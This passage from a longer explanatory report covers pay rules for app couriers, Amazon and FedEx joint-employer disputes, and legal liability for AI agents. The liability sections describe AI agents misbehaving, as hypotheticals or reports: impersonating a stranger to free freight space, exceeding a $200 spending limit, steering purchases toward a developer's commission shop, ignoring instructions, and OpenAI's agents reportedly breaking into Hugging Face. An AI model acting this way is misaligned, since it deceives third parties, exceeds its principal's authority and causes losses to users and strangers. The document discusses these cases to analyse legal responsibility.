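| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −26 per cent |
| Monthly delivery earnings | — | No change after the first month |

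Total pay per delivery also includes bonuses and later adjustments. Base pay doubled on deliveries within the city, but the effect on these couriers' base pay looks smaller because they did about half their work outside it.

The drop in deliveries almost exactly offset the higher pay per delivery. A courier who made 100 deliveries at $10.37 each earned $1,037 before the law, compared with $1,031 for 74 deliveries at $13.93 each after it. Monthly base pay rose, so couriers would have earned more if tips per delivery had not fallen.

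An and colleagues found no clear fall in the hours couriers worked, although their estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data were more detailed, the wait between deliveries grew by about five minutes, from six or seven before the law, and couriers travelled further between jobs.

The economists think this happened because anyone could still sign up. Higher pay per delivery attracted new couriers while higher prices reduced orders, so each courier waited longer between orders, until hourly pay fell back to about its previous level. Within three months, people who had started after the law were making most of the Seattle deliveries recorded by Gridwise. In the economists' model, a minimum per task raises couriers' earnings only if something limits entry and customers are not very sensitive to price. In New York, a cap on licences limits entry to ride-hailing, and the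 apps' login restrictions limit entry to delivery work.

Gridwise covers only about a tenth of the state's platform drivers and probably overrepresents the most active ones. Occasional couriers may have gained a little, but the estimates for them are too uncertain to tell. The study also covers only the law's first six months. Uber Eats and Instacart may have restricted tipping partly to turn couriers against the law, in which case the loss of tips could shrink once the companies accept the law.

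A company can also set a pay floor itself. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines one at Lyft, reports that it raised both utilisation and rider demand, and suggests that such floors could replace minimum-pay laws. But a company can withdraw a voluntary floor when the floor stops being profitable, much as Uber withdrew its drivers' pricing tools in California.

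### Proposition 22 and engaged time

California's Proposition 22 also counts only engaged time. It guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the local minimum wage for that time, plus 30 cents, adjusted for inflation, for each engaged mile. If a driver's earnings over a pay period, excluding tips, fall short of the guarantee, the company pays the difference.

The table covers a worker who is logged in for 40 hours and engaged for 24 of them. It leaves out mileage payments and uses California's 2026 statewide minimum wage of $16.90 and Seattle's original 2024 rate.

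| Rule | Hours and rate | Weekly guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 22 | 24 hours at $20.28 | $487 |
| Seattle | 24 hours at $26.40 | $634 |
| California minimum wage, if all logged-in time counted | 40 hours at $16.90 | $676 |
| New York couriers, alternative method | 24 hours at $36.88 | $885 |

New York's figure is higher partly because its rate includes an allowance for expenses and injuries. The difference in method is clearer within California. Proposition 22 guarantees this driver $12.17 for each logged-in hour, or 72 per cent of the minimum wage. The guarantee reaches the minimum wage only when a driver is engaged at least 83 per cent of the time.

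If the same driver needed 50 hours online to find 24 hours of work, Proposition 22 would still guarantee $487. Under New York's standard method, the extra ten hours online would add $221 to what the company owes its couriers as a group. Companies therefore have a reason to limit log-ins in New York but not in California.

Companies redesigned their apps around whichever quantity the pay rule measured. Uber and Lyft reduced recorded idle time, and New York's delivery apps reduced waiting hours. Where tips didn't count toward the minimum, some apps made tipping harder. Even under Proposition 22, the grocery app Shipt stopped its California shoppers from claiming orders at distant stores, because engaged time includes the drive to the store.

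Companies also try to change what counts as paid time. When New York extended its delivery rule to grocery apps in January 2026, Instacart and Shipt argued that their shoppers had no waiting time because they picked orders from a list instead of receiving offers one by one. Shipt also argued that paid time should begin only when the shopper arrived at the store. The city rejected both arguments after Instacart shoppers described waiting 10 to 15 minutes in slow areas for an order worth taking, but it gave the two companies until July to start paying for waiting time under the standard method.

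Enforcement depends on the companies' records as well. In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million for underpaying New York couriers or paying them late. The city found some of the violations by analysing detailed pay data. More than 260,000 people will share about $115 million. The median payment is around $48, but about 4,000 couriers will receive more than $5,000 each (Wuthmann, 2026, *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’*). DoorDash must give the city pay data every month for three years. The city is also working with a workers' group and Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory on software that will let couriers send in their own trip and earnings records, which the city can check against DoorDash's.

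## FedEx and Amazon: monitoring drivers employed by other companies

The delivery apps in New York and Seattle deal with each courier directly. FedEx Ground, FedEx's parcel business, and Amazon instead work through small firms that employ and pay the drivers, while FedEx or Amazon supplies the parcels and sets the standards. Everyone agrees that these drivers are employees, but there is a dispute over whether the larger company employs them too.

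### FedEx's rules in court

FedEx Ground originally signed up its drivers individually as independent contractors. They provided their own vans and paid the running costs, but FedEx's standard contract closely regulated their work. The Ninth Circuit's *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package System Inc* (2014) concerned about 2,300 people who drove for FedEx in California between 2000 and 2007. They had to wear FedEx uniforms, drive approved vehicles and follow grooming standards, and FedEx told them which packages to deliver, on which days and at what times. Its managers could ride along to assess them.

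FedEx argued that it controlled only the results of the work, as any customer may. The appeal judges disagreed because FedEx also regulated details such as drivers' haircuts, which have nothing to do with the results of a delivery. FedEx's best evidence was that drivers could run several routes and hire helpers, but they needed FedEx's consent for extra routes. A lower court had ruled for FedEx on the same contract, according to Proskauer's *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package Sys., Inc* (2014). The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision mainly because the contract gave FedEx "a broad right to control the manner" in which drivers worked.

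The same judges ruled for FedEx's Oregon drivers that day. In 2015 FedEx settled the California case for $228 million, an average of about $99,000 per driver before legal fees. A year later it agreed to pay $240 million to drivers in 20 other states.

FedEx said in 2014 that since 2011 it had contracted only with incorporated businesses that treated their drivers as employees, so the 2014 rulings can't have caused the switch to this model. More likely causes are a California appeal court's 2007 decision against the company and a $319 million federal tax assessment the same year, which the tax agency later withdrew.

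Under the new model, the contractor decides who drives, when, and for how much. FedEx still puts its brand on the vans, sets service standards and has power over the contractor's income. In 2022 it ended its contracts with Spencer Patton, one of its largest contractors, after he campaigned publicly for better terms.

### Amazon's delivery partners

Amazon started its delivery partner programme in June 2018, when the weaknesses of FedEx's original model were well known. It invited people to start delivery companies with as little as $10,000 and run up to 40 vans, and estimated that owners could make $75,000 to $300,000 a year. Amazon arranged discounts on vans, uniforms and insurance. By 2024 it reported about 4,400 partners and 390,000 drivers worldwide, or about 89 drivers per partner.

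The partner is the legal employer, but Amazon's software directs much of the working day.

Amazon's software divides a depot's packages into routes and puts the stops in order. The driver follows the route in Amazon's Flex app, scans each package and often photographs it on the doorstep, so Amazon knows where each driver is and how fast the route is going. If a driver falls behind, the partner's dispatcher can send another driver to help.

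Partners' drivers have also used Mentor, a phone app that scores them on hard braking, sharp acceleration, speeding and phone use. Drivers complained in 2021 that it counted incoming calls as distraction even when they did not answer.

In early 2021 Amazon began fitting vans with cameras made by Netradyne, a company that sells driver-monitoring systems. Each unit has four lenses, one facing the driver. Software looks for events such as a missed stop sign, an unfastened seat belt or a glance at a phone, plays a spoken warning for some of them and uploads the clip. Drivers told the news site Motherboard that the system also flagged them when they checked a mirror or another car cut in front of them. A driver's employer could appeal, but the driver had to notice the error and the employer had to find time to dispute it.

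Amazon combines these events with delivery results, such as the share of packages delivered, into a weekly scorecard for each partner. Partners with high ratings, such as "Fantastic", receive bonuses, while those with persistently low ratings can lose routes or their contracts.

Suppose a partner runs 30 vans seven days a week, each delivering 200 packages a day, and a top rating adds 10 cents a package. The bonus is $4,200 a week, or about $218,000 a year, which could be most of the owner's profit by Amazon's estimates. One driver who keeps setting off the camera puts that money at risk, so the partner has a strong financial reason to retrain or dismiss the driver even if Amazon doesn't order it.

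The safety scores can also conflict with the delivery schedule. Motherboard reported in 2021 that some partners had told drivers to switch Mentor off so that they could drive faster and finish on time.

### Do the cameras make drivers safer?

Amazon reported that accidents fell by 48 per cent when it tested the cameras over more than two million miles of delivery routes between April and October 2020. Stop-sign violations fell by 20 per cent, distracted driving by 45 per cent and driving without a seat belt by 60 per cent.

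The behavioural figures are plausible. In a 2017 trial, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health compared commercial drivers who received warning lights in the cab, drivers who received the lights and coaching from a supervisor, and drivers who received neither. Risky driving fell significantly only in the group with coaching. Cameras can therefore improve driving, but much of the effect may depend on what a manager does with the footage, and in Amazon's system that manager usually works for the delivery partner.

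The accident figure is harder to assess because Amazon gave neither the number of accidents nor a comparison group. A fall from 200 accidents to 104 over the same mileage would be very unlikely to be luck, but a gap as large as 20 to 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Traffic also changed sharply during those months of the pandemic.

In 2022 the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analysed injury data that Amazon's delivery partners had filed with the federal workplace-safety agency. It found that nearly one in five drivers had been injured in 2021 and that the injury rate had risen by about 40 per cent in a year. Amazon replied that the analysis covered fewer than a tenth of its partners and that cameras had helped reduce accidents by nearly half. The unions have an interest in the findings because they want to organise these drivers, but the data came from the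 drivers' employers.

The two sets of figures measure different things, so both could be right. Cameras can prevent collisions but not sprained backs or falls on customers' steps, and those risks grow with the number of packages and stops on a route, which Amazon sets.

### When two companies are both employers

Under federal labour law, a worker can have two employers at once. If Amazon is a joint employer of a partner's drivers, it has to bargain with their union and can be liable for violations of their right to organise. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces that law, has repeatedly changed its test for joint employment. In 2015 it decided that indirect control, or a contractual right to control that a company never used, could count towards joint-employer status. In 2020 it adopted a narrower rule. *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard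 in "Ministerial" Action* (James and Blakely, 2026) explains that the NLRB issued a broader rule in 2023, but a federal court struck it down before it took effect.

The NLRB formally restored the 2020 text in February 2026 with its *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026), this changed nothing in practice because the narrower rule had applied since the court's decision. Under that text, a joint employer must possess and exercise "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of the job. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) list these terms as wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction.

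FedEx's contract would have been much weaker evidence in *Alexander* under the 2020 rule, because the rule requires actual control and the Ninth Circuit relied on a right to control. The rule also gives examples of conduct that falls short of direct control, and several resemble Amazon's system.

| Feature | Argument that Amazon is an employer | Amazon's best answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|
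| Route app | It gives each driver individual tasks | Telling another firm's workers what to do, where and when is not supervision if it leaves out how |
| Camera warnings | They tell drivers how to drive while they are driving | These are basic safety standards |
| Driver scores | They work like performance reviews | The partner decides what follows from them |
| Barring a driver from Amazon's routes | The driver has no other work at the partner | Refusing to let someone work under a contract is not a dismissal |
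| Money for partners to raise pay | Amazon influences wages | The partner sets each wage |

The camera warnings look like the strongest evidence against Amazon, since they concern how a driver does the work, and the rule counts such instructions. The arguments about pay and dismissal are weaker because a partner makes the final decision, even if the scorecard leaves it little choice.

The requirement that a company actually exercise control may not last. The Service Employees International Union has challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that a reserved right to control should be enough (Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, in *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*). Congress is also considering bills that would write a narrow test into law.

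### The Palmdale drivers

The main test of Amazon's model came from Palmdale, California, where a partner called Battle-Tested Strategies delivered only for Amazon. Around 20 April 2023, the company recognised the Teamsters union as its drivers' representative and agreed a three-year contract with it, starting on 1 May. The union then asked Amazon to bargain too, and to provide documents on the wages Amazon required partners to pay, its part in discipline and scheduling, and the technology it used to track drivers. Amazon refused both requests.

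The NLRB's *Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint, and Notice of Hearing* (2024) alleges that Amazon then inspected the partner's vans more often and took more of them off the road. It also alleges that Amazon began reducing the partner's routes in May, removed the last of them on 23 June, and ended the contract the next day. The drivers lost their jobs less than eight weeks into their union agreement, and Amazon did not have to dismiss any of them itself.

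Amazon says it ended the contract because of unpaid insurance and repeated safety violations, including faulty brakes. According to the board's complaint, Amazon gave the partner notice on 14 April, before the partner recognised the union. According to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer*, prosecutors dismissed a charge that the termination was retaliation but found that Amazon had made unlawful threats and should have bargained over the effects of the termination.

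In August 2024 the board's regional office in Los Angeles concluded that Amazon was a joint employer of the drivers. This was a decision to prosecute, not a ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds*, 2024). Another regional office soon reached the same conclusion about a different partner (FreightWaves, *Second regional NLRB office rules that Amazon, delivery service partners employ drivers*). The formal complaint in the Palmdale case alleged that Amazon had "possessed and exercised control" over the partner's labour policy, which closely follows the wording of the 2020 rule. The remedy prosecutors sought included a notice to drivers through the Flex and Mentor apps, because Amazon already used them to communicate with drivers.

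Hearings began in September 2025. Amazon asked the federal courts to stop them, but the Ninth Circuit refused on 29 December in *Amazon.com Services LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (Gibson, 2026). In April 2026 the board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, moved to settle before the judge could rule. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Labor Board Pushes to Settle Major Amazon Contractor Case* (2026) described this as averting a possible landmark decision.

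The judge approved the settlement in late May. It gives about 84 workers two weeks' pay each and states that Amazon does not admit to being a joint employer. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* estimated the cost at $250,000, assuming pay of $1,500 a week. The partner's owner opposed the deal. The Teamsters (2026) said the settlement rescued Amazon from a trial it was losing, while Amazon said the judge had found major gaps in the case. On 28 May, the union asked the board for permission to appeal. The official case record, the NLRB's *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*, still listed the case as open in August.

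In June the general counsel offered Amazon a similar settlement in another joint-employer case. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee wrote to her on 1 September that both deals went ahead over workers' objections and appeared to violate her office's own guidance. At least one newer charge, about a partner in Victorville, California, was open when the board published its record (NLRB's *Amazon.com Services, LLC and Amazon Logistics, Inc*).

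Joint-employer claims can still succeed. On 21 August 2026 the appeals court in Washington enforced an order against two cleaning companies as joint employers of janitors in San Francisco, according to the NLRB (2026). The companies had fired the janitors for picketing in 2014, twelve years before the ruling.

### Giving up control or giving up the employment contract

Uber in California and Glovo in Spain tried to avoid employing their workers by loosening control over them. FedEx and Amazon kept much of their control but had other companies employ the drivers, as Uber Eats did with its European fleets.

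| | Loosening control | Moving the employment contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gives up | Some power over prices, refusals or working hours | Direct hiring, pay and dismissal |
| Operating cost | Workers may turn down jobs the company needs done | Fees that cover wages, payroll taxes and the partner's profit |
| Worker's position | Few employment rights unless a court steps in | Employment rights, mainly against a small firm |
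| Main legal risk | Back pay and fines across the whole workforce | Joint-employer claims, often one partner at a time |

Having partner companies employ the drivers suits a company that needs predictable work. Uber found its service harder to run when drivers could see destinations and refuse trips. Amazon can't easily let drivers choose their parcels, because every package on a van has to be delivered that day. As employers, its partners can require drivers to turn up and finish the route.

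Drivers gain employment rights that many app couriers lack, but they lose a practical way to bargain with the company that controls their workload. If a union wins a better contract from one partner, that partner's costs rise, and Amazon can send the parcels to another.

The arrangement gives less protection against claims from injured outsiders, where the joint-employer rule does not apply. A Georgia jury assigned Amazon 85 per cent of the blame after a partner's van injured an eight-year-old, and set damages at $16.2 million. Injured people's lawyers have a strong reason to pursue Amazon because a small partner may have little beyond its insurance. The same problem arises in proposals for thinly funded AI companies. The routes and cameras can be evidence in such cases that Amazon controlled the driving, even if they are not enough to make it an employer under labour law.

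Unions have begun to look for rules that do not depend on the federal board. Law360's *NYC In Spotlight Of Teamsters Latest Amazon Push* reported in August 2026 that New York had become the focus of the Teamsters' campaign at Amazon. The city's proposed Delivery Protection Act would license delivery depots and require safety training, and its supporters say it would make Amazon recognise the drivers as its employees. The World Socialist Web Site's *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026), which is hostile to both Amazon and the union's leaders, objects that even the original bill would leave Amazon in charge of the pace of work and the surveillance of drivers.

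## The AI agent as a tool: the company or user answers for it

Uber drivers and Amazon couriers can own property, sue and pay damages however the law classifies them, but an AI system cannot. A 2026 article in the Solicitors Journal explains that in most countries only a person or a recognised entity such as a company can owe compensation, so a court has to trace an AI agent's act to one of them. That will usually be the developer, which built the agent, or the deployer, the company or user that put it to work.

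The article found no court decision directly about AI agents, but it describes courts in several countries focusing on the people behind software rather than the software itself. For example, *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020) was an English dispute over an AI-run investment strategy. The claims, for breach of contract and misrepresentation, were against the firms involved, not the software.

### The airline's chatbot

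Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot also linked to a page with the real policy, which required passengers to apply before flying. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt sought the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

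Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won under the ordinary rules of negligent misrepresentation, which Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* sets out. Air Canada owed him a duty of care and was careless about the accuracy of the chatbot's answer, which was wrong, and he lost money by relying on it. The tribunal awarded him $812.02, including tribunal fees.

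*Moffatt v Air Canada* is a modest precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and Air Canada apparently gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The tribunal therefore had no reason to consider whether a supplier should share the cost, or whether a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would still be liable for a wrong answer.

### California bars one defence

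California legislators discussed the case in 2025 while considering Assembly Bill 316, which would ban defendants from avoiding liability by blaming an autonomous AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and offered Air Canada as an example of one that had tried it. It quoted a news report in which the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". In the decision, which Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes, those words are the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, so Air Canada may not have made exactly that argument.

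California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was partly at fault.

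Suppose $2,000 worth of fish spoils in the earlier example, where a shop's AI agent cancels a stranger's shipment. The shop cannot defend itself by saying the AI agent acted on its own. It can argue that the fish had already gone bad, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the developer was to blame. A jury could then assign part of the fault to the developer or the freight company, but presumably none to the AI agent, which is neither a person nor an entity in law. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that companies should document who is responsible for what when they build and deploy AI agents.

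The owner of the fish still has to prove every part of the claim. Assembly Bill 316 removes an excuse but does not create a new right to compensation.

### When nobody was careless

Most claims by outsiders depend on negligence, which requires a person to pay for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A shop that lets software cancel shipments can foresee that the software will sometimes cancel the wrong one.

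The defence is stronger when the act is unusual. Suppose the shop told its AI agent to find space on a full lorry, and the agent emailed the freight company in the stranger's name to give up the stranger's place. Few shopkeepers would expect that. The developer might have, if its own tests had shown AI agents impersonating people to reach a goal. So the same act can be foreseeable to the developer but not to the deployer.

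Proving carelessness is harder. The Solicitors Journal article asks what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. One answer in American law is the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, which treats a precaution as necessary if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the AI agent wrongly cancels one shipment in 10,000 and each mistake destroys $2,000 worth of goods, the expected loss is 20 cents per shipment. A shop that skipped an effective 5-cent check was careless and has to pay. If the only effective check cost 50 cents, skipping it was reasonable and the stranger bears the loss.

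The shop would be more exposed to liability if an employee had made the mistake. A clerk who cancels the wrong shipment has probably been careless, and vicarious liability makes the employer pay even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, said in a non-binding statement in July 2026 that this doctrine is difficult to apply directly to AI. Unless courts extend the doctrine, a shop could reduce what it owes to outsiders by replacing the clerk with an AI agent that makes just as many mistakes.

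Causation can also be hard to prove. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that an AI system can cause harm even when its developer has done everything properly, so it may be impossible to tell whether better work would have prevented a particular accident. Suppose an error costs someone $100,000 and better testing would have had a 30 per cent chance of catching it. The claim would usually fail, because the claimant has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. In some medical cases, however, courts compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery. Herbosch suggests using the same method for AI, which would give this claimant $30,000.

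American product liability fills only part of the gap. A manufacturer is liable without proof of fault for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked part, but a design defect generally requires proof that the product could reasonably have been safer. Errors caused by an AI system's training usually count as design defects, so the claimant must again argue about reasonable care. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it caused.

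### The EU's rules for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further because claimants do not have to show that the developer was careless. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including cloud software, is a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An AI agent released earlier stays under the old rules until an update, or its own continued learning, changes it substantially.

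Injured people will also depend on national laws, as couriers do under the Platform Work Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, that had finished writing the product liability rules into national law about three months before the deadline. Twelve had draft laws.

The company that develops an AI agent counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells it under its own brand. If a bank offers customers an AI agent built on another company's model, and a fault in the model makes the AI agent defective, a customer can claim full damages from either company. A shop that only uses the bank's AI agent is not a manufacturer, and outsiders would have to sue it under ordinary negligence or contract law.

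A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and its ability to keep learning after release. A warning alone cannot make an unsafe product acceptable. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour, which removes much of the foreseeability problem.

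A developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers already know that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions, so this defence looks weak for familiar failures and stronger for new kinds. Countries are allowed to restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it altogether.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form that outsiders can understand.

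**Presumptions.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A further presumption suits AI better. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, as it can under the Platform Work Directive.

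The disclosure rule requires a company to hand over only the evidence it holds, so one that never recorded what its AI agent did has little to disclose and may avoid the first presumption. The preamble closes this gap only where another law requires logs, by presuming that a product without them is defective. A company without records would also struggle to rebut the other presumptions, which may be a better reason to keep records.

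The largest limit is the kind of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage or lost data.

| The AI agent's mistake | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Turns off the heating, and pipes burst in a home | Yes |
| Books the wrong $600 flight | No, because the loss is purely financial |
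| Cancels a company's shipment | No, because the victim is not an individual |
| Sends private messages to the wrong person | No, though data-protection law may help |

AI agents that handle money and messages will mostly cause the kinds of loss that the directive excludes. Moffatt's claim would also have failed under it because he lost only money.

### What OpenAI's terms leave to the user

Companies can use contracts to decide who pays for losses that these laws do not reach. OpenAI's "dots" are personal AI agents that run continuously and work through the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make the user responsible for what a dot does and shares on their behalf, including its purchases. The user must also set suitable limits, review actions and messages, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

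With certain exceptions, OpenAI does cover business customers elsewhere against claims that its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property. The section on dots has no similar protection.

Purchases need confirmation if the user pays with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched the day it updated the terms. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Face ID check for each purchase and payment tokens that replace the card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that users keep their card's existing protection for eligible disputes. For other actions, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can write their own rules and that there is a separate check before a dot acts. The page also describes ways to follow a dot's work, but the service terms mention logs only for administrators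 of organisations' accounts. The terms therefore give an ordinary subscriber no right to a record of what went wrong.

Suppose an American user asks a dot for a flight to Portland, meaning Portland, Maine, and it selects Portland, Oregon. The user glances at the approval screen and confirms a $600 ticket. Under OpenAI's terms, the user pays. A card dispute would probably fail because the airline supplied the ticket that the user approved. If the user sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by claiming that the dot had acted autonomously. The approval screen prevents some mistakes, but OpenAI could use the user's confirmation as evidence that the user was at fault.

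European users have more protection, at least for the harms the product directive covers. A contract cannot exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so OpenAI could have to pay if a dot deleted a European family's photos, whatever its terms. OpenAI could argue that the family had failed to supervise the dot, because a victim's own fault can reduce compensation. But under the directive, manufacturers should allow for predictable lapses of concentration, and people who approve dozens of requests a week will predictably stop reading them.

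Banks are also passing the risk to customers. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A payment token avoids this problem because the user never has to share a password or card number.

These terms don't bind outsiders, who can sue the developer directly. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' own accounts. A federal judge found that the marketplace was likely to win under computer-fraud laws, even though the customers had allowed the access. The judge's order is on hold during an appeal.

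### Is existing law enough?

Herbosch makes the most developed case that existing law is adequate, with adjustments. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else and spread the cost through its prices. Users should pay when they understand the risk and take it anyway, like a doctor who treats a patient solely on a chatbot's analysis. Courts already apply both principles to ordinary products. Herbosch also argues that overly strict liability could delay useful tools and the benefits to society as AI improves. The longer version, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), adds that judges have handled similar uncertainty about causation in medical cases for years. The UK statement and a Singapore government discussion paper from May 2026 also found that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases if courts adapted them.

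The best reply is that this approach depends mostly on the adjustments, which few courts or legislatures have made. Herbosch concedes that, without a presumption of causation or something similar, victims bear the burden themselves and companies have less reason to prevent harm. The European Commission proposed such a presumption in 2022, in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

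Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari said the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her argument is incomplete because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies, and fines do not compensate victims.

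AI agents can also cause damage before anyone sells them, a concern Jahangir (2026) raised with the Italian socialist Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In summer 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product directive would not help Hugging Face because it covers only individuals, and Assembly Bill 316 would only remove one possible defense for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

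Existing law is easier to defend when an AI agent harms its user than when it harms a stranger. A user can choose a different agent, limit its spending or do the task personally, while the owner of the spoiled fish had no say in using the agent and no contract with anyone who did. Strict liability for harm to strangers would make the shop pay the 20 cents per shipment that its agent now costs other people. Careful companies would pay less than careless ones because they would make fewer mistakes, although critics object that strict liability treats the two alike.

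## The AI agent as a legal agent: acting for a principal

Estate agents, company buyers and shop clerks all act on behalf of someone else, their principal, and agency law sets out the legal consequences. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty.

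Software cannot agree to anything, so an AI agent does not meet this definition. Courts could still apply the rules by analogy to decide when a user is liable for what an AI agent did, or they could treat the company that runs the AI as the agent.

### A purchase over the limit

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a printer for no more than $200. The agent buys one for $290 from a shop where she has an account and a saved card, although another shop sells the same printer for $190.

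An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the task. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail, for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. An agent who picks a $95 service over a less reliable $75 one is probably acting within that authority. One who spends $150 is not, and may have to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, the AI agent could choose the shop and the delivery date but could not spend more than $200.

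The user probably has to pay the shop anyway, because of apparent authority. This rule protects outsiders when something the principal has done leads them to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The agent's own assurances are not enough. Here the user gave the software her login and card, and the shop saw an ordinary order from a regular customer. The result could be different if the AI agent had mentioned the $200 limit to the shop's sales software, because the shop would then have known that the order exceeded it.

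A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the user learns the price and then starts using the printer, she has accepted the whole purchase and can't keep the printer for only $200.

The duty of loyalty would matter if the AI agent chose a more expensive shop because its developer earns a commission there. A human agent who took a secret commission would have to hand it over to the principal. Riedl and Desai point out that the user of an AI agent may never learn that a cheaper offer existed.

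So far the answers are much the same for a human assistant and an AI agent, but they differ on who covers the loss. A human assistant who ignored the limit would owe the user the extra $90. An AI agent has no money, and the developer's terms may leave the loss with the user, as OpenAI's terms do for its dots.

She would also need to prove what she told the AI agent. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would help her do that. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would require consumer AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable permission and to keep records of their actions.

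### Contracts made by software

American law already addresses part of this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it at the time. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract just because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds.

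Attribution means legally treating an act as a particular person's. Under the model law, a shop can prove attribution with any relevant evidence, such as a login. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The drafters' official comments describe it as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

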